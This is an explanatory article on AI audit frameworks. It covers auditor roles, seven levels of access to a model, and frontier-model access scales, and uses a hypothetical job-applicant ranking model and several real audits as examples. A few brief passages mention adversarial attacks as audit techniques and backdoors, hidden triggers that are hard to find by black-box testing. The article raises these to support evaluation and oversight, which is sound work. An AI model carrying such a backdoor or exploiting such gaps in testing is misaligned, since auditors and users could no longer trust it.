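# Scope and depth of access in AI audit frameworks

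## What an AI audit is, and what scope and depth mean

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. Regulators, accountancy firms, academics, journalists and separate teams inside AI companies carry out such audits. Many auditors work from an audit framework, a published set of questions, requirements or steps for auditing AI systems. Frameworks differ in scope, meaning the subjects, system parts and time period that an audit covers. They also differ in depth of access, meaning how much of the system, its data and its records the auditor may inspect or use. The organisation whose AI system is under audit, called the auditee, often helps decide both the scope and the depth of access.

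### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that some writers use these words interchangeably while others distinguish sharply between them. The differences affect who does the work and what happens once it is done.

An evaluation measures or analyses something about a system, such as how often it makes mistakes. Anyone can do one, including the people who built the system. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations against transparent criteria. *AI auditing* (2024) adds that an audit's purpose is accountability, so its result must inform a judgement that has consequences. By that definition, many academic papers that measure fairness in the abstract are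 not audits. A company's own staff can still perform an audit if they are separate enough from the engineers who built the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers the terms "evaluation" or "assurance" for a product team's checks on its own work.

Audits are meant to bring about accountability, but they often fail to. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", where an audit satisfies a standard on paper and lends credibility to a system without achieving what the standard's creators wanted. Diakopoulos makes the related point that an audit produces information, which somebody else has to act on.

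An impact assessment describes the harm a system might do. The organisation typically writes it itself, usually before the system is in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several that the law requires. Canada's assessment for automated decisions by federal institutions is a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation.

Certification is a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. According to NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, an independent evaluation has to come first. So an audit can lead to a certificate, but many audits end in a list of recommendations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that a list of recommendations is too weak for external audits, which should produce a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people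 can act on.

### Who the auditor is

Cen and Alur sort auditors by employer. An internal auditor comes from within the auditee. An external auditor is an outsider the auditee hires, normally under a contract that sets the audit's scope. A third-party auditor is an outsider the auditee has not hired, such as a regulator, a journalist or a nonprofit.

Other authors apply the same labels to different people. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls a hired consultancy a "second party". *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "external" for both hired audit firms and unhired civil society groups. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues chose the term "cooperative" for their own audit, because earlier usage assumed that external auditors have no privileged access. They were outsiders, but a hiring-software company had paid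 them and given them access to its source code.

| Source | The auditee's own staff | Outsiders it hires | Outsiders it does not hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| Verma and colleagues | internal | external | external |
| Wilson and colleagues | internal | cooperative | external |

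In draft guidance from ISO (2025), the international standards body, a second-party audit is one that a company performs on its own suppliers. The term "third-party audit" can mislead because it suggests that nobody with a stake in the result is paying. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), auditees pay for most of the algorithmic audits called third-party. In Cen and Alur's terms, those are external audits.

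Some of these labels also imply a level of access. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) avoids this by treating the auditor's identity and level of access as two separate dimensions. A hired accountant may see only policy documents, while a researcher with no contract may have a legal right to a platform's data, as Cen and Alur note of the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Where AI auditing came from

In *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) treats the AI audit as a young branch of the IT audit, which grew out of financial auditing. In the 1960s companies began to keep their accounts on computers. Accountants who vouched for the figures then had to understand the programs that produced them, and some specialised in this. In 1969 these specialists formed a professional association, now called ISACA.

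IT auditors' work then expanded after an accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Enron had hidden billions of dollars of debt, and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, had signed off on its financial statements anyway. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made companies report on whether their internal controls over financial statements worked. Because those statements came out of IT systems, IT auditors had to examine who could get into the systems, who could change them, and whether any one person had too much access.

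An IT auditor asks the client a list of predetermined questions, and the client answers with evidence that it is in control. AI audit frameworks largely use the same method. Sewandono gathered fourteen of them and merged their questions into one list under seven headings, including privacy, fairness, transparency and technical robustness. Some frameworks also prescribe steps. Wilson and colleagues roughly followed a procedure that begins with scoping, continues with interviews with the people involved and document collection, and ends with testing and reflection. When Sewandono interviewed several AI auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm, they had no agreed rulebook. They were assembling questions from a range of frameworks and had trouble deciding which ones were relevant.

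AI auditing also has roots in social science. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), connects AI audits to the studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to check whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. Metaxa's early example of an AI audit is SABRE, American Airlines' booking system. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from its search results and used those results to compile evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

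These two histories lead to conflicting definitions of how much access an audit involves. A company under financial audit has to hand over its books, whereas the rival airlines could see only what SABRE displayed. Metaxa accordingly defines an AI audit as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals, but hopes that regulators will one day compel companies to provide more access. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires formal access for the audits it proposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models, goes further and includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition. It concludes that, by this standard, frontier AI auditing did not exist as of December 2025.

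### A model that ranks job applicants

In a hypothetical case, a software company (the developer) sells a model that ranks job applicants, and a retail chain (the employer) uses it to fill a post that attracts 2,000 applications. The model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, and recruiters read only the 200 with the highest scores. This volume is realistic. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,404 applications per position at one real vendor.

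Five terms from machine learning describe what the developer has built.

- Training data are the examples a model learns from, here past applications together with a record of whom employers hired and how those people performed.
- The model is the mathematical procedure that turns an input (an application) into an output (a score).
- Weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how each detail of an application affects the score.
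- Gradients are calculations of how much a result, such as the score or the model's error, would change if someone slightly altered a weight or an input, and training uses them to improve the weights step by step.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, for example on the retail chain's own past hires.

Besides the model, the AI system includes the form that applicants fill in, the software that extracts details from their CVs, the cut-off at 200 and the screen on which recruiters see the ranking.

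Neither the developer nor the employer has everything an auditor might want. The developer has the weights, the source code, the training data, the design documents and the results of its own tests. The employer has the applications, the log of scores, the lists of people it interviewed and hired, and whatever applicants chose to disclose about their sex or ethnicity. An auditor who wants to know whether the ranking reduces women's chances of getting an interview may therefore need the cooperation of both companies, even if only one of them is the auditee.

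### Broad and shallow, narrow and deep

The scope of an audit of the applicant-ranking model determines whether it covers privacy as well as fairness, whether it includes the recruiters' decisions, and whether it looks at last year's applicants or at a version not yet on sale. Bogen describes a range from open exploration to a single metric. For this model, an auditor could explore what harm the ranking might do to anyone, or measure only whether women reach the top 200 at least four-fifths as often as men.

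Depth of access describes how the auditor can answer the audit's questions. The auditor might read the developer's records, submit invented applications and note the scores, or examine the model's internals and retrain it, with several levels in between. Diakopoulos argues that access has to match the scope. The example supports this, because contracts and privacy notices will show whether the employer told applicants about the software, but not whether the model scores two equally qualified people differently.

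Two audits of real recruitment software show that an audit with broader scope does not always have greater depth.

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) lists ten areas that the auditors reviewed at every organisation, including security, transparency, contracts, human review, and accuracy and bias. The auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and reviewed documents such as system specifications. The report does not list model testing among their methods. These methods uncovered serious problems. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from just a name. The auditors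 made 296 recommendations, and the organisations accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. But reading documents and interviewing staff can establish only that a provider monitors its tool for bias. To measure the bias independently, auditors would need data or access to the tool.

Wilson and colleagues did almost the reverse in the summer of 2020. They audited pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and uses the results to recommend whom an employer should consider. They tested one claim, that the company's models comply with the four-fifths rule. Under this US guideline, a hiring process invites scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. They had access to the source code, internal manuals and eight of the notebooks in which the company's data scientists build models, including one with the full data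 from a completed client project. They also fed the software manipulated training data to see whether a biased model could pass the company's fairness check. None did, and pymetrics passed the audit.

In their peer-reviewed account, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson and colleagues (2021) state that they did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. They also excluded privacy law, cybersecurity, fairness to combined groups such as Asian women, and the company's annual re-check of models already in use.

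That last exclusion mattered. Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the outcomes of about four million applications that pymetrics had processed between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all of them, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But US guidelines apply the rule job by job, and on that basis 10.62% of the positions tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants. This does not make the 2020 audit wrong. Its auditors had confirmed that the company's code tests every model before release on a held-out set of past players, who may differ from the people who later apply for a particular job. To find the disparity, an auditor needed records of who had applied and whom the models had recommended, which the source code does not contain.

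## Seven levels of access to an AI system

Reading a company's policies and running its source code are both forms of access, so auditors need a way to describe how much access they had. *Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022) proposed a scale of seven levels. Much of the literature had recognised only the "black box", which an auditor can use but not open, and the "white box", which an auditor can inspect in full. The scale added levels between these extremes, partly so that a business could find a degree of disclosure it was comfortable with. Two of the paper's three authors are founders of Holistic AI, which sells audits.

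*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) describes the same seven levels but calls them "phases". The word is misleading because the levels are different arrangements between auditor and auditee, not steps an auditor has to go through in order.

### What each level adds

Koshiyama and colleagues define most of the levels with symbols. For the applicant-ranking model, *f* is the model, *x* is its input, the applications, and *y* is what happened to those applicants, such as whether an employer hired them and how well they did the job. θ stands for the model's parameters, which include its weights. *L* is the learning objective, the formula that training minimizes, usually a measure of error. *L*(*f*θ(*x*), *y*) measures how far the model's scores are from what happened. Level 1 gives the auditor none of this expression, and Levels 2 to 6 each add one piece of it. Level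 7 adds the model's design.

| Level | What the auditor receives | A test this makes possible | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Answers and records about how the developer built the model | Check whether anyone looked for an imbalance between men and women in the training data | Its procedures |
| 2. Model access, *f*(·) | The ability to submit invented applications and see their scores | Change only the first name on an application and see whether the score moves | Scores, and perhaps the names and ranges of the input fields |
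| 3. Input access, *f*(*x*) | Also the past applications used in training and validation | Compare the shares of men and women who score above the cut-off | Applicants' data |
| 4. Outcome access, *f*(*x*), *y* | Also the record of whom employers hired and how they performed | Compare the scores of men and women who did well in the job | Hiring and performance records |
| 5. Parameter control, *f*θ(*x*), *y* | Also the ability to adjust the model's parameters | Alter the parameters slightly and see whether the ranking changes a lot | A means of adjusting the model, but not its design |
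| 6. Learning objective, *L*(*f*θ(*x*), *y*) | Also the objective and the training procedure | Retrain the model to narrow the gap between men and women, and measure the loss of accuracy | What the training rewards |
| 7. White box | Also the model's type and architecture, and everything else the developer knows | Check whether the developer had good reasons for choosing this type of model | Everything, usually under a confidentiality agreement |

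At Level 1 the auditor never uses the model and relies on checklists, which might combine a regulator's guidelines with the company's own. Koshiyama and colleagues think this is probably enough for low-stakes uses such as sales forecasting.

At level 2, the black box, no applicant's data change hands, so the developer and the auditor need no data-sharing agreement, and the auditor can automate most of the work. But the auditor has to make up applications without knowing what real ones look like. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the scheme, adds that the developer might share the names, types and ranges of the input fields. That helps, but if the invented applicants all have degrees and the retail chain's real applicants are mostly school-leavers, the results may not apply to the real applicants.

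The difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters a great deal for fairness. Suppose the developer's data cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model scores 120 of the men and 80 of the women above the cut-off. The selection rates are 12% and 8%, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor with Level 3 access can calculate this if the data include people's sex, but cannot tell whether the men were better candidates.

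Level 4 access helps to answer that. Suppose that 100 of the men and 100 of the women went on to do well in the job, and that the model had scored 60 of those men and 40 of those women above the cut-off. The model therefore overlooked good female candidates more often than good male ones. Koshiyama and colleagues call the Level 3 comparison "equality of outcome" and the Level 4 comparison "equality of opportunity". The "outcome" in "equality of outcome" is the model's decision, whereas in "outcome access" it is what happened in reality. Outcome data for a hiring model are very incomplete, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done.

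With access to real inputs, an auditor can also try to infer whether a particular person's application was in the training data, or build a simpler, more explainable model that approximates the original. With access to outcomes as well, the auditor can measure accuracy and look for "concept drift", where the relationship between applications and job performance has changed since training.

At Level 5 the auditor can adjust the model without knowing what type of model it is or what objective it learned from. A developer could provide this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the auditor's software send instructions to the developer's. The access is mainly used to check how stable the scores, explanations and bias measurements are. Both Koshiyama and colleagues and Akula and Garibay note that an auditor who makes some assumptions could in practice retrain the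 model at this level. At Level 6 the auditor no longer has to guess the objective, but still does not know the model's family or, for a neural network, how many neurons it has. Level 7 provides that information.

The levels can be hard to apply. In the 2024 paper, Koshiyama and colleagues place New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, at Level 4 because the audits measure differences in outcomes between groups. Yet by their own definitions, Level 3 access is enough to calculate whether a model selects one group less often than another.

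Levels 3 to 6 also provide only the developer's training and validation data. Auditors with that access could still miss disparities among real applicants, like those at pymetrics.

### More detail, less concealment

Koshiyama and colleagues claim that the scale has two "monotonic" properties, meaning that each moves in only one direction as the level rises. Detail (the accuracy and richness of the audit) increases, while concealment (the amount of information hidden from the auditor) decreases. They add that an auditor at Level 7 can carry out every analysis available at lower levels, whereas an auditor at a lower level can use a higher level's techniques only by making assumptions.

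Their own ratings support a weaker version of this. They rate detail as low at Level 1, medium at Levels 2 and 3, between high and medium at Level 4, high at Levels 5 and 6, and very high at Level 7. Concealment falls from very high to low, with ties at the same levels. Neither rating changes between Levels 2 and 3, although by Level 3 the developer has handed over the applications of thousands of people. Detail never falls and concealment never rises from one level to the next, but the ratings are judgements, and a company's lawyers might well see the step from Level 2 to Level 3 as the biggest.

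A more serious problem is that the papers are inconsistent about which level gives the least access. Koshiyama and colleagues show the most concealment at Level 1 in their table, but describe Level 2 in their text as having the least disclosure. Akula and Garibay call the black box the lowest degree of access in one section, but start their scale with process access in the next. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (2021), which applies the idea of access levels to hiring software, treats the black box and process access as the same thing.

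The confusion probably arises because Levels 1 and 2 offer different kinds of information, and neither level includes everything the other does. A Level 1 auditor of the applicant-ranking model learns how the developer built it but never sees it score anyone, while a Level 2 auditor sees as many scores as the developer allows but may learn nothing about how the model was built.

Higher levels of access give an auditor more detail about the model's behaviour, but not always about the other things an auditor might want to know. The ICO's audits of recruitment tools relied on Level 1 access, which the scale ranks as the least detailed, yet they covered contracts and human review, which nobody could examine by submitting invented applications.

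### Matching access to risk

Akula and Garibay also offer a rule for choosing the depth of access based on the risk. Koshiyama and colleagues' 2024 paper contains a very similar rule.

| Type of access | Akula and Garibay | Koshiyama and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Minimal risk, monitoring required | Low risk, no oversight needed |
| Black box | Minimal to medium risk, no monitoring required | Low to medium risk, little oversight needed |
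| Grey box | Moderate risk, some monitoring required | Medium risk, some oversight needed |
| White box ("glass box" in Akula and Garibay) | Medium to high risk, complete supervision required | Medium to high risk, full oversight necessary |

Akula and Garibay's first two lines seem to be swapped, since they require monitoring for the safest systems and none for slightly riskier ones. Akula and Garibay probably meant the version in the 2024 paper, where oversight rises steadily with risk. They also never define "glass box", which presumably means the white box.

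Neither version has a category for systems that are simply high-risk, and neither explains how to measure risk or who should do it. Both also use four types of access to cover seven levels. Checklists clearly belong to Level 1 and the white box to Level 7, but Koshiyama and colleagues apply the label "grey box" only to Level 4, which leaves Levels 3, 5 and 6 without a place in the rule. If a regulator told the developer of the applicant-ranking model to provide grey-box access, the developer could reasonably ask whether that included control of the parameters. Koshiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an executive or regulator without technical knowledge would struggle to choose the right level, and suggest a toolkit to help.

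Advice conflicts on how much access an audit of hiring software needs. Koshiyama and colleagues' table lists recruitment as the typical use for Level 3, below credit scoring at Level 4 and facial recognition at Level 5. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* classes recruitment systems as high-risk and recommends a high level of access. On that view, Level 3 would be too shallow for the applicant-ranking model.

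The rule could also give the riskiest systems the least independent auditors, since those systems would need white-box audits and mostly insiders would conduct them. Koshiyama and colleagues consider white-box access more suitable for internal auditors or in-house consultants because it may require confidentiality and intellectual property agreements. Their example is the self-driving car.

### What lies outside the box

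In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose a different scheme, intended for external auditors. They take three categories from software testing and security and add two of their own.

- Black-box access lets auditors design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which it chooses its outputs.
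- White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it.
- De facto white-box access lets auditors run any process they like on the system indirectly, without being able to copy its parameters.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

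The paper then lists fifteen techniques an auditor might use and marks which kinds of access allow each one. Many of them are "attacks", meaning searches for inputs that make a system fail. For the applicant-ranking model, an attack might look for a phrase that pushes an unqualified applicant into the top 200. An auditor with black-box access has to try one phrase after another, whereas an auditor with access to gradients can see which changes are likely to raise the score. The following table groups the fifteen techniques.

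| Techniques | Black | Grey | De facto white | White | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, manual attacks and two kinds of automated attack (4) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities (1) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks that use gradients or internal states, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning (5) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Copying the parameters (1) | no | no | no | yes | no |
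| Assessing methodology, assessing data, using source code, designing tests to complement the developer's own (4) | no | no | no | no | yes |

In the first four columns, each level of access allows every technique that the previous levels allow, with totals of 4, 5, 10 and 11. The last column, outside-the-box access, allows four techniques, none of which white-box access allows, so the levels can't all be ranked on a single scale.

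An auditor with the weights of the applicant-ranking model could discover that it marks people down for career breaks. The weights would not show whether the developer knew about this or had tried to fix it, or why it had used one retail chain's past hires as training data. An auditor with all the records but no access to the model might learn all of that but still have to rely on the developer's word for how large the effect was.

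Casper and colleagues' result depends partly on their definitions. They define white-box access as access to the system alone, whereas Koshiyama and colleagues' Level 7 includes everything the developer knows, including its records. With Level 7 defined that broadly, the seven levels still appear to form a single scale, but no level fits an auditor who has a lot of one kind of access and little of the other. This situation is common, because anybody can download and inspect the weights of an "open-weight" model, even if its developer has published little about the training data.

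The two dimensions are also not completely separate. Koshiyama and colleagues point out that an auditor can sometimes infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data, without seeing the data. Records can also make access to the model more useful. Casper and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning, which needs carefully chosen settings that a developer may have spent weeks or months finding. An auditor who has the weights but not those settings must work them out from scratch.

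De facto white-box access can also let an auditor learn more without the developer giving more away. It allows every white-box technique that Casper and colleagues list except copying the parameters, which an audit does not need. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor sends it instructions through an API. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, use them to write tests, and submit the tests for the developer to run on the real model and data.

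Such an interface is difficult to design. Casper and colleagues warn that some seemingly harmless results, such as the products of weights and the signals passing through them, could let someone reconstruct the parameters. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests, with a procedure for settling disputes. Their alternative is to have auditors work on site with the full model in a secure room. These arrangements also weaken the case for leaving white-box audits to insiders.

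### Scales for the most capable models

Three publications from 2026 propose scales of access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues try to clarify it by separating access to the model, information about it, and time.

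Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information for at least 20 business days. The black-box access includes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the filters on inputs and outputs. AL2 adds grey-box access, with fine-tuning and output probabilities, and more detail about the company's own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and allows more than 20 business days. They wrote that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

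Neither the seven levels nor Casper and colleagues' five categories include the time evaluators are given, but too little time can cancel out the benefit of other access. External evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and that extra documents lose their value because evaluators have no time to read them.

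They also conclude that the three aspects do not appear to be substitutes. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by black-box testing, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. However, they accept some trade-offs. Output probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline because they give more precise estimates from fewer test runs. They most plausibly mean that one kind of access can save effort on another but cannot replace it. Charnock and colleagues allow a company to provide different levels on different dimensions, in which case a single label such as AL2 no longer describes what it has provided.

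*Frontier AI Auditing* grades the confidence that an audit can justify. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" combine access to models with access to the company:

- AAL-1 typically takes between a few weeks and a few months. It relies on black-box access, limited documents and some interviews, and auditors largely believe what the company tells them. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
- AAL-2 takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors get grey-box access, internal records and interviews across several departments, and repeat some of the company's own tests.
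- AAL-3 lasts for years, with white-box access and the authority to examine any system or decision.
- AAL-4 is continuous, and its methods, such as hardware checks and unannounced inspections, should catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

The proposal describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible.

Unlike the others, this scale addresses whether the auditor is examining the right model. The developer of the applicant-ranking model could give an auditor complete white-box access to one version while the retail chain used another. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors check that the model they are examining is the one in use.

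The many schemes use the same terms differently. Koshiyama and colleagues use "grey box" to mean a model plus data on real outcomes, while Casper and colleagues use it to mean a model plus a partial view of its internals. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box and de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues also class logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next word or word fragment, as grey-box information, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists them alongside black-box access at AAL-1.

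*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) comes closest to abandoning a single ranking of access levels. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, presents access as a grid with seven rows. Three rows cover querying the model, reading its internals and changing them. The other four cover its configuration, its training and test data, the tools connected to it, and the computers it runs on. For each row, the report describes what an evaluator would get at AL1, AL2 or AL3, levels taken from Charnock and colleagues.

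A grid can record that an evaluator may read a model's weights but not change them, or may see test results but not training data. But the borrowed labels don't mean the same thing in every paper. Charnock and colleagues include the chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put the system prompt and the raw chain of thought in AL2. A reader told that an evaluation had AL1 access therefore can't tell whether the evaluators saw either.

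## Access to data, documents and staff

An auditor can learn a great deal about an AI system without using the model, from the developer's data and records and from its staff, who remember things nobody wrote down. Casper and colleagues' "outside-the-box access" covers most of this material, but auditors with this access may see very different amounts. One may see only a model card, a short summary that many developers publish with a model, while another sees the complete records of training and testing.

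### What each source can establish

An auditor of the applicant-ranking model could use six sources outside the model.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whose applications the model learned from, and how many were women's | Whether the model picked up an imbalance |
| Source code | Which details of an application the software reads and what it does with them | How the weights affect the score, and whether this version is the one in use |
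| Design records | What the developer meant to build and which alternatives it rejected | Whether it built what it described |
| Logs | Which scores the system gave, and who changed it and when | Anything the software does not record |
| Internal test results | What the developer measured, and what it therefore knew | What it did not test or did not hand over |
| Interviews | How people do the work, and which records are worth asking for | Whether their account is correct |

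Training data can help an auditor trace a problem to its cause. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the national audit office, gives an example in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). Suppose a government once put more effort into catching benefit claimants who hid that they lived with a partner than into catching other types of benefit fraud. A model trained on the case files will be better at predicting that type of fraud. If women commit it more often, the model will direct more checks at women, and the checks will uncover more offences by women. But an auditor could not learn from the files alone that the earlier enforcement had been uneven, and would also need policy documents from the time or access to somebody who worked there.

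Data can also lead an auditor to suspect something that turns out to be false. The Dutch police had collected people's nationality for a crime prediction system, which broke the rule against gathering more data than necessary, but they did not use it in the calculations. An auditor has to look at the model or the code to find out whether such data was used.

The value of source code access to auditors is disputed. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is more plausible for a neural network, whose behavior depends mostly on its weights, than for a system built from explicit rules and formulas. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) describes an error that the Dutch justice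 inspectorate found in a system of explicit formulas. Someone had swapped formulas in an algorithm that estimates whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. By the inspectorate's calculations, this led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of cases. A person who read only the design documents could easily miss such an error, because those documents describe the intended formulas, but comparing them with the code would expose it.

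Auditors have to compare a system's input with its output, because logs can miss failures. The Court of Audit found that organisations processing large volumes of data often relied on error messages and took their absence as a guarantee that everything worked. If 2,000 applications go into the ranking software and 1,980 scores come out, 20 applicants have no score, possibly without any error appearing in the log.

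Internal test results have a similar weakness, since test data can share the flaws of the training data. If the developer tests its ranking model on the retail chain's past hires, a model that has learned the recruiters' prejudices will score well, because the score measures agreement with the recruiters' decisions.

### Existence, accuracy and practice

Suppose the developer's manual says that a data scientist checks every new version of the model for bias before release. The auditor asks for evidence and receives a report on the current version, in which women's selection rate is 0.85 of men's. A checklist might now have a tick next to "bias testing", but the tick could mean any of the following:

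- **A record exists.** The auditor has opened the report and seen that it covers bias.
- **The record is accurate.** The auditor has taken the underlying data, repeated the calculation and also got 0.85.
- **The developer follows the practice.** The auditor has taken the list of releases from the software's change log, found a bias report for each one that predates its release, and asked the data scientists what they do when a version fails.

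Whether a test report exists, whether it is accurate, and whether the company tests every version are separate questions. A company might have written one accurate report and no others. A careful team might test every version without recording the results. Or there might be a report for every release, all produced by a script that contains an error. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a document exists, but checking a practice requires a sample of cases over months and usually conversations with the people involved.

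Frameworks do not always separate these findings. A single question in the Court of Audit's own framework covers both whether an organisation has described roles and responsibilities and whether it applies them in practice. An organisation that has described roles but does not apply them would need two different answers. Another question covers only whether documentation of the design exists.

### What an ISO certificate covers

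Audits under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, examine the organisation and check more than whether documents exist. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide what to do about them, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, technical documentation and suppliers, and an organisation may leave some out if it gives reasons.

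Certification normally has two stages. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the management system is ready for a full audit. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people are following it. They return for periodic checks, and the certificate has to be renewed after three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, including what their auditors need to know about AI.

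A certified developer of the applicant-ranking model would therefore have a procedure for assessing bias, and auditors would have found evidence that staff use it. The standard sets no acceptable selection ratio. A developer whose model failed the four-fifths rule could still be certified if it had identified the problem and was dealing with it under its own risk criteria, while a developer with a fair model could be denied certification because it had no procedure.

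### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit tried to judge particular algorithms largely from documents and conversations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court developed one in 2021 in consultation with many public bodies. The requirements cover governance, data and model, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles apply to all four.

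The Court then asked nine organisations to explain how they had reduced each risk in the framework and to support their explanations with documents. At least two auditors assessed each reply. The organisation could respond and send more evidence, and the auditors then assessed it again. The whole team compared the nine cases for consistency. The auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk by default, but the auditors could lower that rating if the context or another measure justified it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

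| User | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Finds the address for a traffic fine | Met the requirements |
| Driving licence authority (CBR) | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data-exchange body | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments worth checking | Met the requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Sorts applications for Covid support by risk | Failed, mainly on IT management |
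| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps assess housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime will occur | Failed on several points |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several points |
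| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed on several points |

The three algorithms that passed are all technically simple. The Court chose algorithms because it considered them risky, so its failure rate of six in nine does not apply to the government as a whole. It also considered only algorithms in use, which excluded the earlier risk model that the benefits department had stopped using in 2020. The data protection authority had found discriminatory use of nationality in that model.

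The Court based its different verdicts on different kinds of evidence. The collection agency had a written agreement with the vehicle registry about the quality of its service, and the auditors also saw that, in practice, the agency regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. The enterprise agency used lessons from earlier rounds of Covid support to improve its algorithm, but had no recorded analysis of how its awards differed from what people had applied for, so the Court could not tell whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications.

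On IT management, six organisations could not establish whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to staff who needed it. The Court found that they could not show they were in control, which was enough to fail them under its method. It did not report that anyone had abused the access.

The Court's conclusion about bias was similarly limited. It wrote that it could not rule out bias, because most of the organisations had never checked for it. The auditors had been allowed to see the models and said they could explain in outline how the models worked, but their description of the method does not mention running tests on them. Somebody would have had to measure the passport software's error rates to find out whether it rejects some groups' photos more often.

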